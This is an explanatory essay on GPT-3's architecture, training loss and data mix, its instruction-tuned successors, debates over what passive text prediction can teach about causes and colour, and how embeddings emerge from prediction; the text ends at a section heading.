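# What GPT-3 learned from predicting text, and whether its embeddings show an understanding of any domain

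## How GPT-3 was built and trained

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and can write by picking likely ones. OpenAI introduced it in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that a single neural network, trained only to predict the next piece of text, could translate, answer trivia questions and add numbers when given a few examples of the task in its input.

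GPT-3 was trained on existing text from the web, books and Wikipedia. It was a passive learner, because it neither selected its training text nor acted on the things the text describes. The network represents words and passages as long lists of numbers called embeddings, of which there are several kinds. Whether these numbers reflect the structure of a subject such as colour or compass direction, or only which words tend to appear near each other, depends heavily on what the network computes and what its training rewarded.

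### From a sentence to a probability

GPT-3 takes in and predicts text in units called tokens. A token is usually a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about 0.7 words. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (or weights), which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Nearly all of them are in its 96 layers, which are stages of computation that run one after another. The text that a user supplies for the model to continue is called the prompt. The prompt and its continuation must together fit into a window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words.

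Take the prompt "The opposite of north is". GPT-3 turns it into a prediction as follows.

1. A tokenizer, a separate program that OpenAI carried over from the earlier model GPT-2, cuts the prompt into tokens. Here there are five, one per word.
2. The network looks up each token in a table and retrieves a vector of 12,288 numbers. At this stage "north" has the same vector in every sentence. The network then adds a second vector for the token's position, because "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" contain the same tokens.
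3. The first layer updates all five vectors. Its attention stage lets each position draw on information from earlier positions, but never from later ones. Attention has 96 parallel parts, called heads, and each works with 128 numbers (96 × 128 = 12,288). A feed-forward stage then processes each position separately.
4. The other 95 layers do the same with their own parameters. In alternate layers, attention covers only a restricted band of positions, which saves computation. By the top of the stack, the vector above "is" carries information about the whole prompt.
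5. The network compares that final vector with every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token i a score zᵢ. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For example, "south" might get 0.60, "not" might get 0.05, and thousands of other tokens would share the rest. To write text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the computation again.

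Nearly all of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are in its 96 layers. Each layer has about 12 × 12,288² parameters, or 1.8 billion, which makes around 174 billion in total. The lookup table in step 2 holds well under one percent of the model's parameters. If GPT-3 has learned how compass directions relate to one another, there is no reason to expect all of that knowledge to be stored in the fixed vector for "north".

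### What the training rewarded

Training runs the same computation on text whose next token is already known. The measure of error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p(next token) over all the predictions:

loss = −(1/N) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the actual token at position t, and N is the number of predictions. The loss is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm. If the next token is "south", to which the model gave a probability of 0.60, the loss for that prediction is −ln 0.60 = 0.51 nats. If the text instead reads "The opposite of north is not east", the next token is "not", to which the model gave a probability of 0.05, and the loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.00 nats. The average of the two is about 1.75 nats. The loss is zero when the model gives the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

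The formula counts whatever the writer wrote as the correct answer, even where the writer was mistaken. It also weights every token equally, regardless of importance, which Brown and colleagues list among the method's limitations. A badly predicted "the" adds as much to the loss as an equally badly predicted "south". GPT-3 learns about a domain only to the extent that doing so helps it predict words.

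Gradient descent calculates how this loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, without a person marking any answer as right or wrong. The calculation starts from the scores in step 5. The correct token's score receives an upward push equal to one minus its probability, so a token that got 0.05 receives a push of 0.95, and one that got 0.60 receives a push of 0.40. Every wrong token's score receives a downward push equal to that token's probability. These pushes are then passed back through all 96 layers. For the largest model, OpenAI averaged them over batches that grew to 3.2 million tokens before each step, for a total of somewhat more than 90,000 steps.

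Training covered 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 billion words, and took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet and is therefore less likely to have leaked into the training data. The previous best for models not trained on that collection was 35.8. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a score of 20.5 means that the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among roughly 20 equally likely options.

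### The training text

Brown and colleagues built the training mix from five sources. The last column gives the number of times the run went through each one.

| Source | Share of training mix | Tokens available | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
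| Wikipedia (English) | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

The shares add up to 101%, presumably through rounding. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and OpenAI used its monthly snapshots from 2016 to 2019. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell curated text from raw crawl, kept mostly the pages that scored as similar to curated text, and removed near-duplicates. This cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. WebText2 consists of web pages that OpenAI gathered by scraping links.

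OpenAI deliberately sampled the datasets unevenly. Wikipedia supplied 0.6% of the available tokens but 3% of the training mix. GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia more than three times over, but on less than half of the filtered crawl. Wikipedia's way of presenting a subject therefore had more influence than its size would suggest. English made up 93% of the text by word count, so whatever GPT-3 learned about colour or direction came mostly from English usage.

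### Learning from the prompt

Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed. GPT-3 can still do tasks that nobody trained it for, if the prompt describes the task or contains examples of it. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning. Their zero-shot prompts contain only an instruction, their one-shot prompts include one worked example, and their few-shot prompts typically include 10 to 100.

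"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes a demonstration in which the prompt defined an invented word, "whatpu", as a small furry animal and gave a sentence that used it. The prompt then defined other invented words for GPT-3 to use. For "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 produced a sentence that began "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift" and went on to mention playing it at home. The word had presumably never occurred in the training text, but definitions followed by examples of usage had occurred many times, as had sentences about instruments. The demonstration was an unscored illustration with a handful of words, and at least one of the other sentences was awkward.

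Examples in the prompt improved GPT-3's scores much more on some tasks than on others. In the paper's symbol-insertion task, the model had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It got 8.26% right with an instruction alone, 45.4% with one example and 67.2% with a hundred. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that it had to answer without looking anything up, the corresponding scores were 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2%. GPT-3 could evidently recall most of the trivia without examples, but it needed examples to show most of its skill at removing symbols.

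Brown and colleagues lean towards the view that the model learns artificial tasks like this symbol task on the spot, rather than using the examples to identify something it learned in training. They say they cannot settle the question in general, and that the answer may vary from task to task.

OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in. This seems not to have mattered much for TriviaQA. GPT-3 scored 71.3% on the 83% of questions with no detected overlap, practically the same as on the full set, so copied test questions can't be the main explanation for its score. The result doesn't show how far GPT-3 could use the facts it had absorbed for anything other than answering trivia.

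### The 2020 model and its tuned successors

Everything so far concerns a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token. OpenAI offered the full-size version to customers as davinci. It was awkward to use because a base model continues text, and a question on a web page is not always followed by an answer. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported an example from Jan Leike, then at OpenAI. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. The tuned version, InstructGPT, replied in simple words that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

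*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made InstructGPT from GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, then trained GPT-3 further on those examples (supervised fine-tuning). The contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the team adjusted GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The last two stages are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter base model.

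These models became the default on OpenAI's paid interface in January 2022, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). From then on, a paper that says it tested "GPT-3" may well have tested a model other than the 2020 one, and the models' names don't make clear which. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) traces the family roughly as follows.

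| Model | Built on | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | – | None: next-token prediction only |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | Supervised fine-tuning |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 series | RLHF |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Optimisation for chat |

OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that contractors had given the top rating. Many people, including specialists, assumed that OpenAI had used RLHF until *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrected the mistake.

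Text-davinci-003 also differs from davinci in its base model, and this difference may matter more than the tuning for the question of what text prediction teaches. The GPT-3.5 series is built on code-davinci-002, a separate base model. According to Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, OpenAI trained the series on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. So if text-davinci-003 handles colour terms better than davinci, the cause could be the human feedback, the newer data or the code, and we can't tell which from the comparison alone.

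Tuning used very little data compared with the original training. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the final stage, while the original training used 300 billion tokens. That seems too little for a model to learn the structure of a whole domain, so most of what a tuned model knows about colour almost certainly comes from prediction. But tuning does change the model's answers. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. A shift like that will affect the results of any study that works by asking questions, even if the model's underlying knowledge has not changed. RLHF also lowered scores on some standard language tests unless the team mixed the original prediction task back in.

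GPT-3 is still useful as evidence because its training was simple, though far stronger models have followed. Current OpenAI models accept images as well as text, according to OpenAI's *Models*, and companies now routinely tune their models on human feedback, so a newer model's success with colour or direction could have several sources. Davinci was trained only to predict text, so any success it has must come from that. The 2020 paper also outlines the data mix and reports results for seven smaller models, from 125 million parameters upwards, each trained on the same number of tokens, which gives some idea of what size alone contributes. Researchers studied GPT-3 heavily while they had access to it, but OpenAI never released its weights and has since withdrawn the model.

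## What can be learned by observing text without acting

A learner is passive when its outputs don't affect the data it will learn from. GPT-3 was strictly passive during training, because OpenAI had fixed the collection of text beforehand and the network's predictions did not change which text it saw next.

Other learners have more influence over their data. Suppose the thing to learn is what colour two paints make together.

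- A passive learner reads a stack of paint recipes that someone else collected.
- In active learning, the learner chooses which questions get an answer. It might ask a painter about blue and yellow because it is least sure of that pair.
- In an experiment, the learner pours two paints together and looks at the result. It sets one thing in the world and observes what else changes.
- In reinforcement learning, the learner also acts, but for a reward. If someone pays for green, it may stop mixing once it has a green that sells, and never find out about orange.

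A passive learner can learn from records of actions, as long as someone else chose those actions. For example, a network that learns to reproduce an expert's recorded moves (imitation learning, or behavioural cloning) is passive because the expert chose the moves. GPT-3 is similar, since its training text often describes people pouring, cutting and testing things.

### Training and use

During training, GPT-3 made each prediction from the real preceding text. If it gave "east" a high probability after "The opposite of north is", but the next word was "south", it still made the following prediction from the text ending in "south". When GPT-3 generates text, its own output becomes part of the input for later predictions.

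Each word GPT-3 generates stays in the prompt, so later predictions build on any bad choice. In the training text, a sentence such as "The treasure lay to the east" usually came from a writer who had already decided where the treasure was, so "east" was good evidence about the rest of the story. When GPT-3 produces "east" by chance, it still uses the word as the same kind of evidence when predicting what follows. This is harmless in a story, but in response to a factual question, GPT-3 can produce a wrong answer and then a paragraph confidently justifying it.

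GPT-3 can also take part in experiments when people use it, which it could not do during its purely passive training. If it outputs "mix the blue paint with the yellow", and a person does so and types in the result, its next prediction depends on an experiment that its output suggested. The result is lost once it leaves the model's context window. Even so, much of the dispute about what passively trained models can learn depends on this ability to take part in experiments after training.

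### What a lower loss rewards

The training loss has one part that no model can remove and one part that it can. For a given context, let f(x) be the frequency with which writers continue with token x, and let p(x) be the model's probability for that token. The expected loss, called the cross-entropy, splits as follows:

−Σ f(x) ln p(x) = −Σ f(x) ln f(x) + Σ f(x) ln [f(x) / p(x)]

The term −Σ f(x) ln f(x) is the entropy of the text. It measures how much writers vary in what they write next, and it doesn't depend on the model. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers' frequencies. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

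Suppose that after "The opposite of north is" writers put "south" 80% of the time, "not" 10% of the time and something else 10% of the time. A model that assigns these probabilities of 60%, 5% and 35% has an expected loss of 0.81 nats. The entropy of the writers' choices accounts for 0.64 nats of that, and the model's error accounts for the other 0.17.

Reducing this error often requires information that the text never states outright. Take the passage "She walked north, turned right and kept going. The sun was setting behind her. She was heading". The next word depends on a hidden fact, the direction of travel. If z stands for the possible directions and c for the context, then

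f(x | c) = Σ_z f(z | c) f(x | z, c)

A model that matches the left-hand side in every such passage gives the same probabilities as a reader who works out the direction and then predicts the word. The model does not have to compute the direction as a separate step, and only experiments on its internals can establish whether it does. But any mechanism with the same effect lowers the loss, and this is the best reason to expect a text predictor to learn something about the world the text describes.

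However, a model can achieve much of the same reduction in loss from shallow cues. A model with no information about the direction would give each of the four compass points a probability of 0.25, for a loss of ln 4 = 1.39 nats. If a crude association, such as "east" often following "turned right", picks the correct word nine times in ten, a model that gives the word it picks a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of 0.43 nats. The model therefore achieves 69% of the possible reduction without tracking anything.

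The remaining 0.43 nats matters only where the next word is a direction. If that happened once in 100,000 tokens, tracking direction perfectly would lower the average loss by about 0.000004 nats. That is a tiny incentive, although such words would come up 3 million times in a training run of 300 billion tokens. So we can't tell from the loss alone which mechanism GPT-3 learned. The two mechanisms make different predictions only in passages where the crude association fails, for example when the walker turns right twice.

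### The causal argument

Many people have thought that passive learners face a stricter limit. The argument runs:

1. Passive data cannot reveal causes.
2. GPT-3 had only passive data.
3. Therefore GPT-3 cannot know causes.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal inference, made a general version of this argument in 2018. He argued that a system which only optimises some property of its observed data stays at the level of association, however sophisticated the property (quoted in Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, 2023).

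A small example shows why the argument is attractive. Two lamps, X and Y, are each on half the time, and they are both on or both off 90% of the time. Either X controls Y or Y controls X.

| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both off | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Only X on | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only Y on | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that Y is on after someone forces X on | 0.90 | 0.50 |

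Each observation is exactly as likely if X controls Y as if Y controls X, so even a billion observations would not change the odds between the two. The results differ only when someone forces X on. If X controls Y, then Y turns on 90% of the time. If Y controls X, forcing X on has no effect on Y, which is still on half the time.

An observer might also read the sentence "We forced X on twenty times, and Y was on in eighteen of them." That result is about 1,570 times more likely if X causes Y than if Y causes X (0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² against 0.5²⁰). Someone who has never touched the lamps can therefore be almost certain that X causes Y.

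The argument therefore uses "passive" in two senses. The claim that passive data cannot reveal causes is roughly right about observational data, meaning data on a system that nobody interfered with, although Lampinen and colleagues note that observations alone can identify the causes in some special cases, such as certain linear systems with fixed noise. The claim that GPT-3 had only passive data is true in the sense that GPT-3 did none of the interfering. But its text surely contained lab reports, recipes, repair guides and debugging threads, which describe people changing one thing and seeing what happened. Those results still come from interventions, even though GPT-3 only read about them. No single meaning of "passive" makes both premises true, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

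This shows only that causal knowledge is possible. A report may leave out who forced the lamp on, or why, and then it is no more informative about causes than an observation. As with any subject, the right conclusion about the lamps lowers the loss only where it helps to predict the words. Sceptics such as Moritz Willig and colleagues, whom Lampinen and colleagues also quote, hold that language models merely recite causal statements from their training data and won't generalise beyond them. Testing that claim requires experiments.

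### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a learner could learn to experiment entirely from records of other people's experiments. They built a simulated system of five variables, A to E, and drew new causal links, strengths and noise levels for every episode. An agent had five steps to experiment. At each step, it could set one variable to −4 or +4 and see the effect on all five. The simulation then selected one variable, and the agent had to make it as large as possible.

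The agent, a transformer network, was trained passively on many episodes in which an expert program intervened on every variable in turn and then took the best action for the goal. The agent learned to predict the expert's next action, which is next-token prediction with actions in place of words. The training episodes covered 1,277 arrangements of links, and D did not affect E, even indirectly, in any of them. In the test episodes, D was on the main causal route to E and the goal was to raise E, so an agent that had only memorised which variables tend to affect E would have done badly.

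The agent earned close to the maximum reward. The team compared its choices with four simpler rules. One repeated the action that had produced the highest value of the goal variable, and another repeated the action that had changed it most, reversing the sign if necessary. The other two picked the variable that best predicted the goal statistically, with or without controlling for the other variables. The agent's choices matched the optimal policy better than they matched any of these rules, so it was apparently using its experiments to work out the new links. In a ten-variable version where only five mattered, it also learned to experiment on just those five, even when that set had not appeared in training.

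The agent's ability to generalise depended heavily on the variety of its training data. It generalised less well with 428 arrangements than with 1,277. With 195, it did poorly and overfitted, meaning that it improved on the training episodes while getting worse on new ones.

The result also depended on the agent being able to intervene at test time. Without the experimental phase, its performance fell sharply. Letting it watch the system without intervening helped a little, but it still did much worse than agents that could intervene. This fits the lamp example, because passive training can teach an agent a general method for finding causes, but the agent still needs evidence about a new system to find the causes at work there, and watching the system is often not enough.

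The team then tested Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, on a text game about objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. Only one of these features counted, and the model wasn't told which. It earned a reward for choosing an object that was unique in that feature. In each of three trial rounds, it was given three identical objects, chose one object and which of its features to change, and then read whether it had earned a reward. In the final round, each object was unique in a different feature, and the model had to choose the one that would earn the reward.

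The prompt contained four complete games played by an expert. Only two of the three features mattered in those games, while only the third mattered in the test game. Chinchilla could solve the test game only when the example games included explanations of the results or step-by-step reasoning. Without them, it had some success on new games where the familiar features mattered, but failed to extend the method to the third feature.

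Chinchilla had considerable help. The expert always tested colour, then shape, then texture, and the team found that this fixed order mattered. They also chose each prompt from ten candidates based on its score on 20 practice games. Chinchilla was following an experimental plan it had been shown, so its final inference is more impressive than its choice of experiments. It is hard to call that inference recitation, because it was a correct conclusion about a feature that never mattered in the examples. GPT-3 may or may not have managed the same in 2020, but Chinchilla's result shows that passive training on text does not rule out this kind of inference.

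In 2021, Pedro Ortega and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that expert demonstrations alone are not, in general, enough for a learner to match the expert once it has to act for itself. The problem arises when the expert knows something that the record leaves out. The simulated expert's experiments were all recorded, so the agent could see what the expert's later choices depended on. Ordinary text is less complete. A medical note may record the treatment but omit the symptom that prompted it, and a reader could then easily learn the wrong lesson about what the treatment does. Lampinen and colleagues accept that this kind of confounding is a real problem and that active learning can be far more effective than passive learning.

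### Why exploration might still matter

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues agree that text carries other people's discoveries, but they doubt that absorbing it enables a system to make new ones. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) compare language models to writing and libraries, which pass on what people have found out but don't investigate anything.

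Their test asked participants to choose a substitute tool. For drawing a circle without a compass, for example, the options were a ruler (which people associate with compasses), a stove, and the right answer, a teapot with a round base. Children aged 3 to 7 chose the useful object 85.2% of the time and adults 95.7%. GPT-4 scored 75.9%, gpt-3.5-turbo 58.9% and text-davinci-003 only 8.87%. Random choice would score about 33%, so text-davinci-003 was systematically wrong, and the researchers report that models tended to choose the ruler. When asked which object goes best with a compass, text-davinci-003 gave the expected answer 59.9% of the time.

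This is good evidence that one descendant of GPT-3 relied on association where it needed to think about shape and function. It is weaker evidence of a limit on learning from text, because GPT-4 came within ten points of the children. GPT-4's improvement doesn't establish that no such limit exists, since GPT-4 had further training beyond prediction. The test also didn't involve exploration, because participants chose from a list.

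Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, emphasize exploration itself more. They argue that a language model can learn that "fire" and "smoke" go together without any idea that fire causes smoke, because it picks up patterns in text written by people who did have that idea. Children, by contrast, seek out the evidence they need. The paper suggests that they may be guided by empowerment, which is the mutual information between a learner's actions and their outcomes, or how much one can tell about the outcome from knowing the action.

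The lamps show how this differs from ordinary correlation. Someone who only watches them will find that X and Y share 0.37 nats of information, whichever one causes the other. Someone who switches X on and off at random will still find 0.37 nats if X causes Y, but zero if Y causes X. A learner that seeks empowerment would stop using a switch that does nothing, and would discover the direction of causation in the process. GPT-3 could not have learned this way in training, because it could not intervene and observe the effect.

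Several of the same researchers then compared how adults and language models explore (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*). They gave participants four objects and a machine that certain objects could switch on. The machine needed all of those objects together in some versions, and any one of them in others. Every possible set of objects, combined with either rule, gave participants 32 hypotheses to choose between.

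The study had 306 adults in three equal groups. Explorers chose their own tests. Each observer watched one explorer's tests and results, so both had the same evidence. Proposers suggested tests but saw the results of an explorer's tests instead of their own. When the machine needed the objects together, 69% of explorers identified the right objects, against 45% of observers and 12% of proposers.

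Explorers and observers had the same information, so the amount of information can't explain the gap between them. Explorers could test whatever they were wondering about at the time, which presumably made the results easier to use. The proposers' very low score is harder to interpret, because seeing the outcome of a different test from the one they had asked for may well have confused them, which is a separate problem from being passive.

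The researchers also gave six language models the explorers' version of the task. The table below shows how many found both the right objects and the right rule.

| | All special objects needed | Any special object enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adult explorers | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| gpt-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| gpt-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
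| deepseek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| deepseek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models fell short of the best human explorers on the harder rule, but they defined that group as the people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten it. On that rule, gpt-5 did better than the average adult. Its successful runs took about 10.4 tests, compared with 11.2 for all successful adults and 8.5 for the top group. The researchers also conclude that language models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests, but their methods describe no passive condition for the models, so it is difficult to see how the data could establish that. Still, most of the other models struggled with the harder rule, so being able to run tests doesn't guarantee using them well.

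### What writers leave out

Another weakness of text as a source of knowledge is that writers rarely mention what their readers already know. For example, the phrase "people murder" is more common than "people breathe", even though people breathe far more often than they murder. This tendency is called reporting bias, and it could be a serious problem for a learner that has only text.

*The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) tested what language models learn about colour from text. It found that "green banana" was 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's digitised books. Paik and colleagues asked people how often 521 common objects appear in each of eleven colours, then compared the answers with word counts and with the predictions of language models. For the 198 objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, the most frequent colour word in the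 books was right 43.9% of the time. The largest GPT-2 was right 40.4% of the time, and RoBERTa, the best of the models, 42.9%. The models' rankings of colours also resembled the word counts more than they resembled people's judgments. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits a model's understanding.

GPT-3 itself did much better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested four sizes of the model on the same objects in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, using a prompt of the form "It is known that most bananas have the color". OpenAI hadn't published the sizes of the versions it sold, so the parameter counts here are outside estimates. The scores are for objects with one typical colour.

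| GPT-3 version | Estimated parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 350 million | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| babbage | 1.3 billion | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| curie | 6.7 billion | 39.9% | 53.5% |
| davinci | 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% |

With five examples, davinci scored almost twice as high as the word counts, and its rankings correlated somewhat more with people's (0.60) than with the counts (0.53). With no examples, its rankings correlated less with people's (0.51) than with the counts (0.62), so the bias had not disappeared. The comparison with GPT-2 understates the improvement, because Paik and colleagues reported each model's best result from several prompts, while Liu and colleagues used only one prompt.

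A likely reason is that GPT-3 learns what follows a given context, while a word count combines all contexts. People write "green banana" when shopping for unripe fruit, for example, but a sentence that begins "most bananas are" makes a general statement and probably continues with "yellow". Liu and colleagues raise this possibility. They also point out that the counts cover only colour words directly before the object, so they miss sentences like "bananas are yellow", which GPT-3 may have memorised. In either case, the information was in the text, and GPT-3 could find it where the smaller models mostly couldn't. The scores don't measure whether GPT-3 had any sense of how the colours relate to one another.

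Other kinds of knowledge may be scarcer. GPT-3's developers noticed informally that it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, which people rarely bother to write about. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), Kamath, Hessel and colleagues measured what people omit from image captions. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, really describe a spatial relation such as "left of". Another 0.1% used negation and 0.2% described an order in time, while the word "black" alone appeared in 3.2%.

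Open-source models that learn from images and captions averaged 54 points below people on tests of these skills. Making the models or their training sets larger did not produce the skills by default. Asking annotators for the missing information worked better. With some existing sets of instructions, annotators wrote two to three times as many descriptions of number and position for the same pictures. These results don't transfer directly to GPT-3, whose training text included much besides captions. Someone giving directions has to say "left" or "north", while someone captioning a photograph usually doesn't. Still, GPT-3's success with typical colours may not carry over to spatial relations.

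### Training beyond prediction

GPT-3's developers did not expect prediction alone to be enough. In 2020 they wrote that useful language systems might be better thought of as "taking goal-directed actions rather than just making predictions", and they suggested learning the goals from people, using reinforcement learning and adding images. Companies have since adopted all three.

Reinforcement learning changes where the training data come from. The prediction loss is an average over text that people wrote. In reinforcement learning the aim is to raise an average over the model's own outputs:

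expected reward = Σ p(y) R(y)

Here y is a complete output, p(y) is the model's probability of producing it, and R(y) is its reward. When training changes p, it changes which outputs the model produces and learns from next, so the model is no longer passive in the sense defined at the start.

How much a model can learn this way depends on where the reward comes from. For InstructGPT, the reward R was the reward model's score, which can teach a model that people like short answers but gives it no new evidence about paint or lamps. A model can learn more with tools. For example, it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, with a reward if the final version works. The error message results from the model's own action, and nobody had to write it down beforehand. If the developer then updates the parameters on many such attempts, the model has learned partly from its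 own experiments, at least about computer programs.

Recent studies suggest that models are still better at interpreting evidence than at choosing which evidence to gather. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* separates the two skills and finds that reasoning longer before answering greatly improves interpretation but only modestly improves the choice of evidence. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) used a task in which players repeatedly choose between options with unknown payoffs. Models that reasoned before answering were more likely to try an option because they were unsure about it, and when the payoffs stayed fixed, some of them explored much as people do. When the payoffs changed over time, even these models almost never deliberately checked whether a poor option had become good.

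## How predicting text produces embeddings, and which vectors are GPT-3's

Embeddings are based on an idea from linguistics called the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris argued for a version of it in 1954, and another linguist, J. R. Firth, wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." For example, someone who reads about "the dorth coast", "a cold dorth wind" and a farm "ten miles dorth of the village" will guess that "dorth" is a compass direction, although nobody has defined it.

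### Turning counts into vectors

The simplest way to apply the hypothesis is to count how often each word appears within a few words of certain other words. The counts here are invented.

| | coast | wind | ripe | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | 8 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| south | 6 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| banana | 0 | 1 | 7 | 20 |

Each row is a vector. Without the last column, "north" is (8, 6, 0) and "south" is (6, 8, 0). Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

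cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top part multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 8 × 6 + 6 × 8 + 0 × 0 = 96. Both vectors have length 10, so the cosine is 96 / (10 × 10) = 0.96. For "north" and "banana", it is 6 / (10 × 7.07) = 0.08. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect the cosine, so a rare word can match a common one that appears in the same contexts.

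With "the" included, the cosine for "north" and "banana" jumps to 0.86, because "the" appears near practically everything. A common remedy is to replace each count with the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words:

PMI(i, j) = ln [Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ)]

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words occur together, and Pᵢ Pⱼ is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. A pair that occurs together twice as often as chance gets ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while "the" gets roughly zero with most words.

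The vectors for "north" and "south" have a cosine of 0.96, even though the words are opposites, because the two words can appear in almost the same sentences. A high cosine therefore shows only that two words belong to the same domain. The arrangement of many vectors is needed to show how the words are related within it.

### Learning the vectors by prediction

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and others at Google released in 2013, produces similar vectors without building a table of counts. One version predicts a word from the words around it, ignoring their order. The other, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle.

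In the usual form of skip-gram, each word has one vector w for when it is the middle word and another vector c for when it is a context word. The program takes a real pair from the text, such as "north" and "coast", and adjusts the vectors to raise w · c. It then pairs "north" with k random words and adjusts the vectors to lower those products, so that the products distinguish real pairs from random ones.

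This amounts to counting. Real examples of a pair turn up at a rate of Pᵢⱼ and random ones at a rate of k Pᵢ Pⱼ, so the best estimate of the chance that an example is real is Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢⱼ + k Pᵢ Pⱼ). The model's own estimate is 1 / (1 + exp(−w · c)). The two are equal when

w · c = ln [Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ)] − ln k

The right-hand side is the PMI minus a constant, as Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014. Word2vec does best at its prediction task by reproducing a table of PMI values, though nobody gave it one.

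The model can't reproduce the table exactly, because a vocabulary of 25,000 words has 625 million possible pairs, too many to store in a few hundred numbers per word. Such models keep the table's strongest patterns, which mathematicians call eigenmodes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on this earlier result. One pattern might have positive values for winter words and negative values for summer words. Each pattern's eigenvalue, λ, measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for, and a word's coordinate for that pattern is its value in the pattern times √λ.

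GPT-3 also gets its vectors by prediction. Its lookup table starts as random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts the vector for "north" whenever the word appears in the training text. If similar text usually follows "north" and "south", their vectors receive similar adjustments and will probably end up close together. However, GPT-3 uses word order, which a co-occurrence table ignores, and its layers can do much of the computation behind its predictions, so Levy and Goldberg's proof doesn't apply to GPT-3.

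The table has 50,257 rows, one per token, and 12,288 columns. That makes 617,558,016 numbers, or about 0.35% of GPT-3's parameters.

### Tokens that hardly appeared in training

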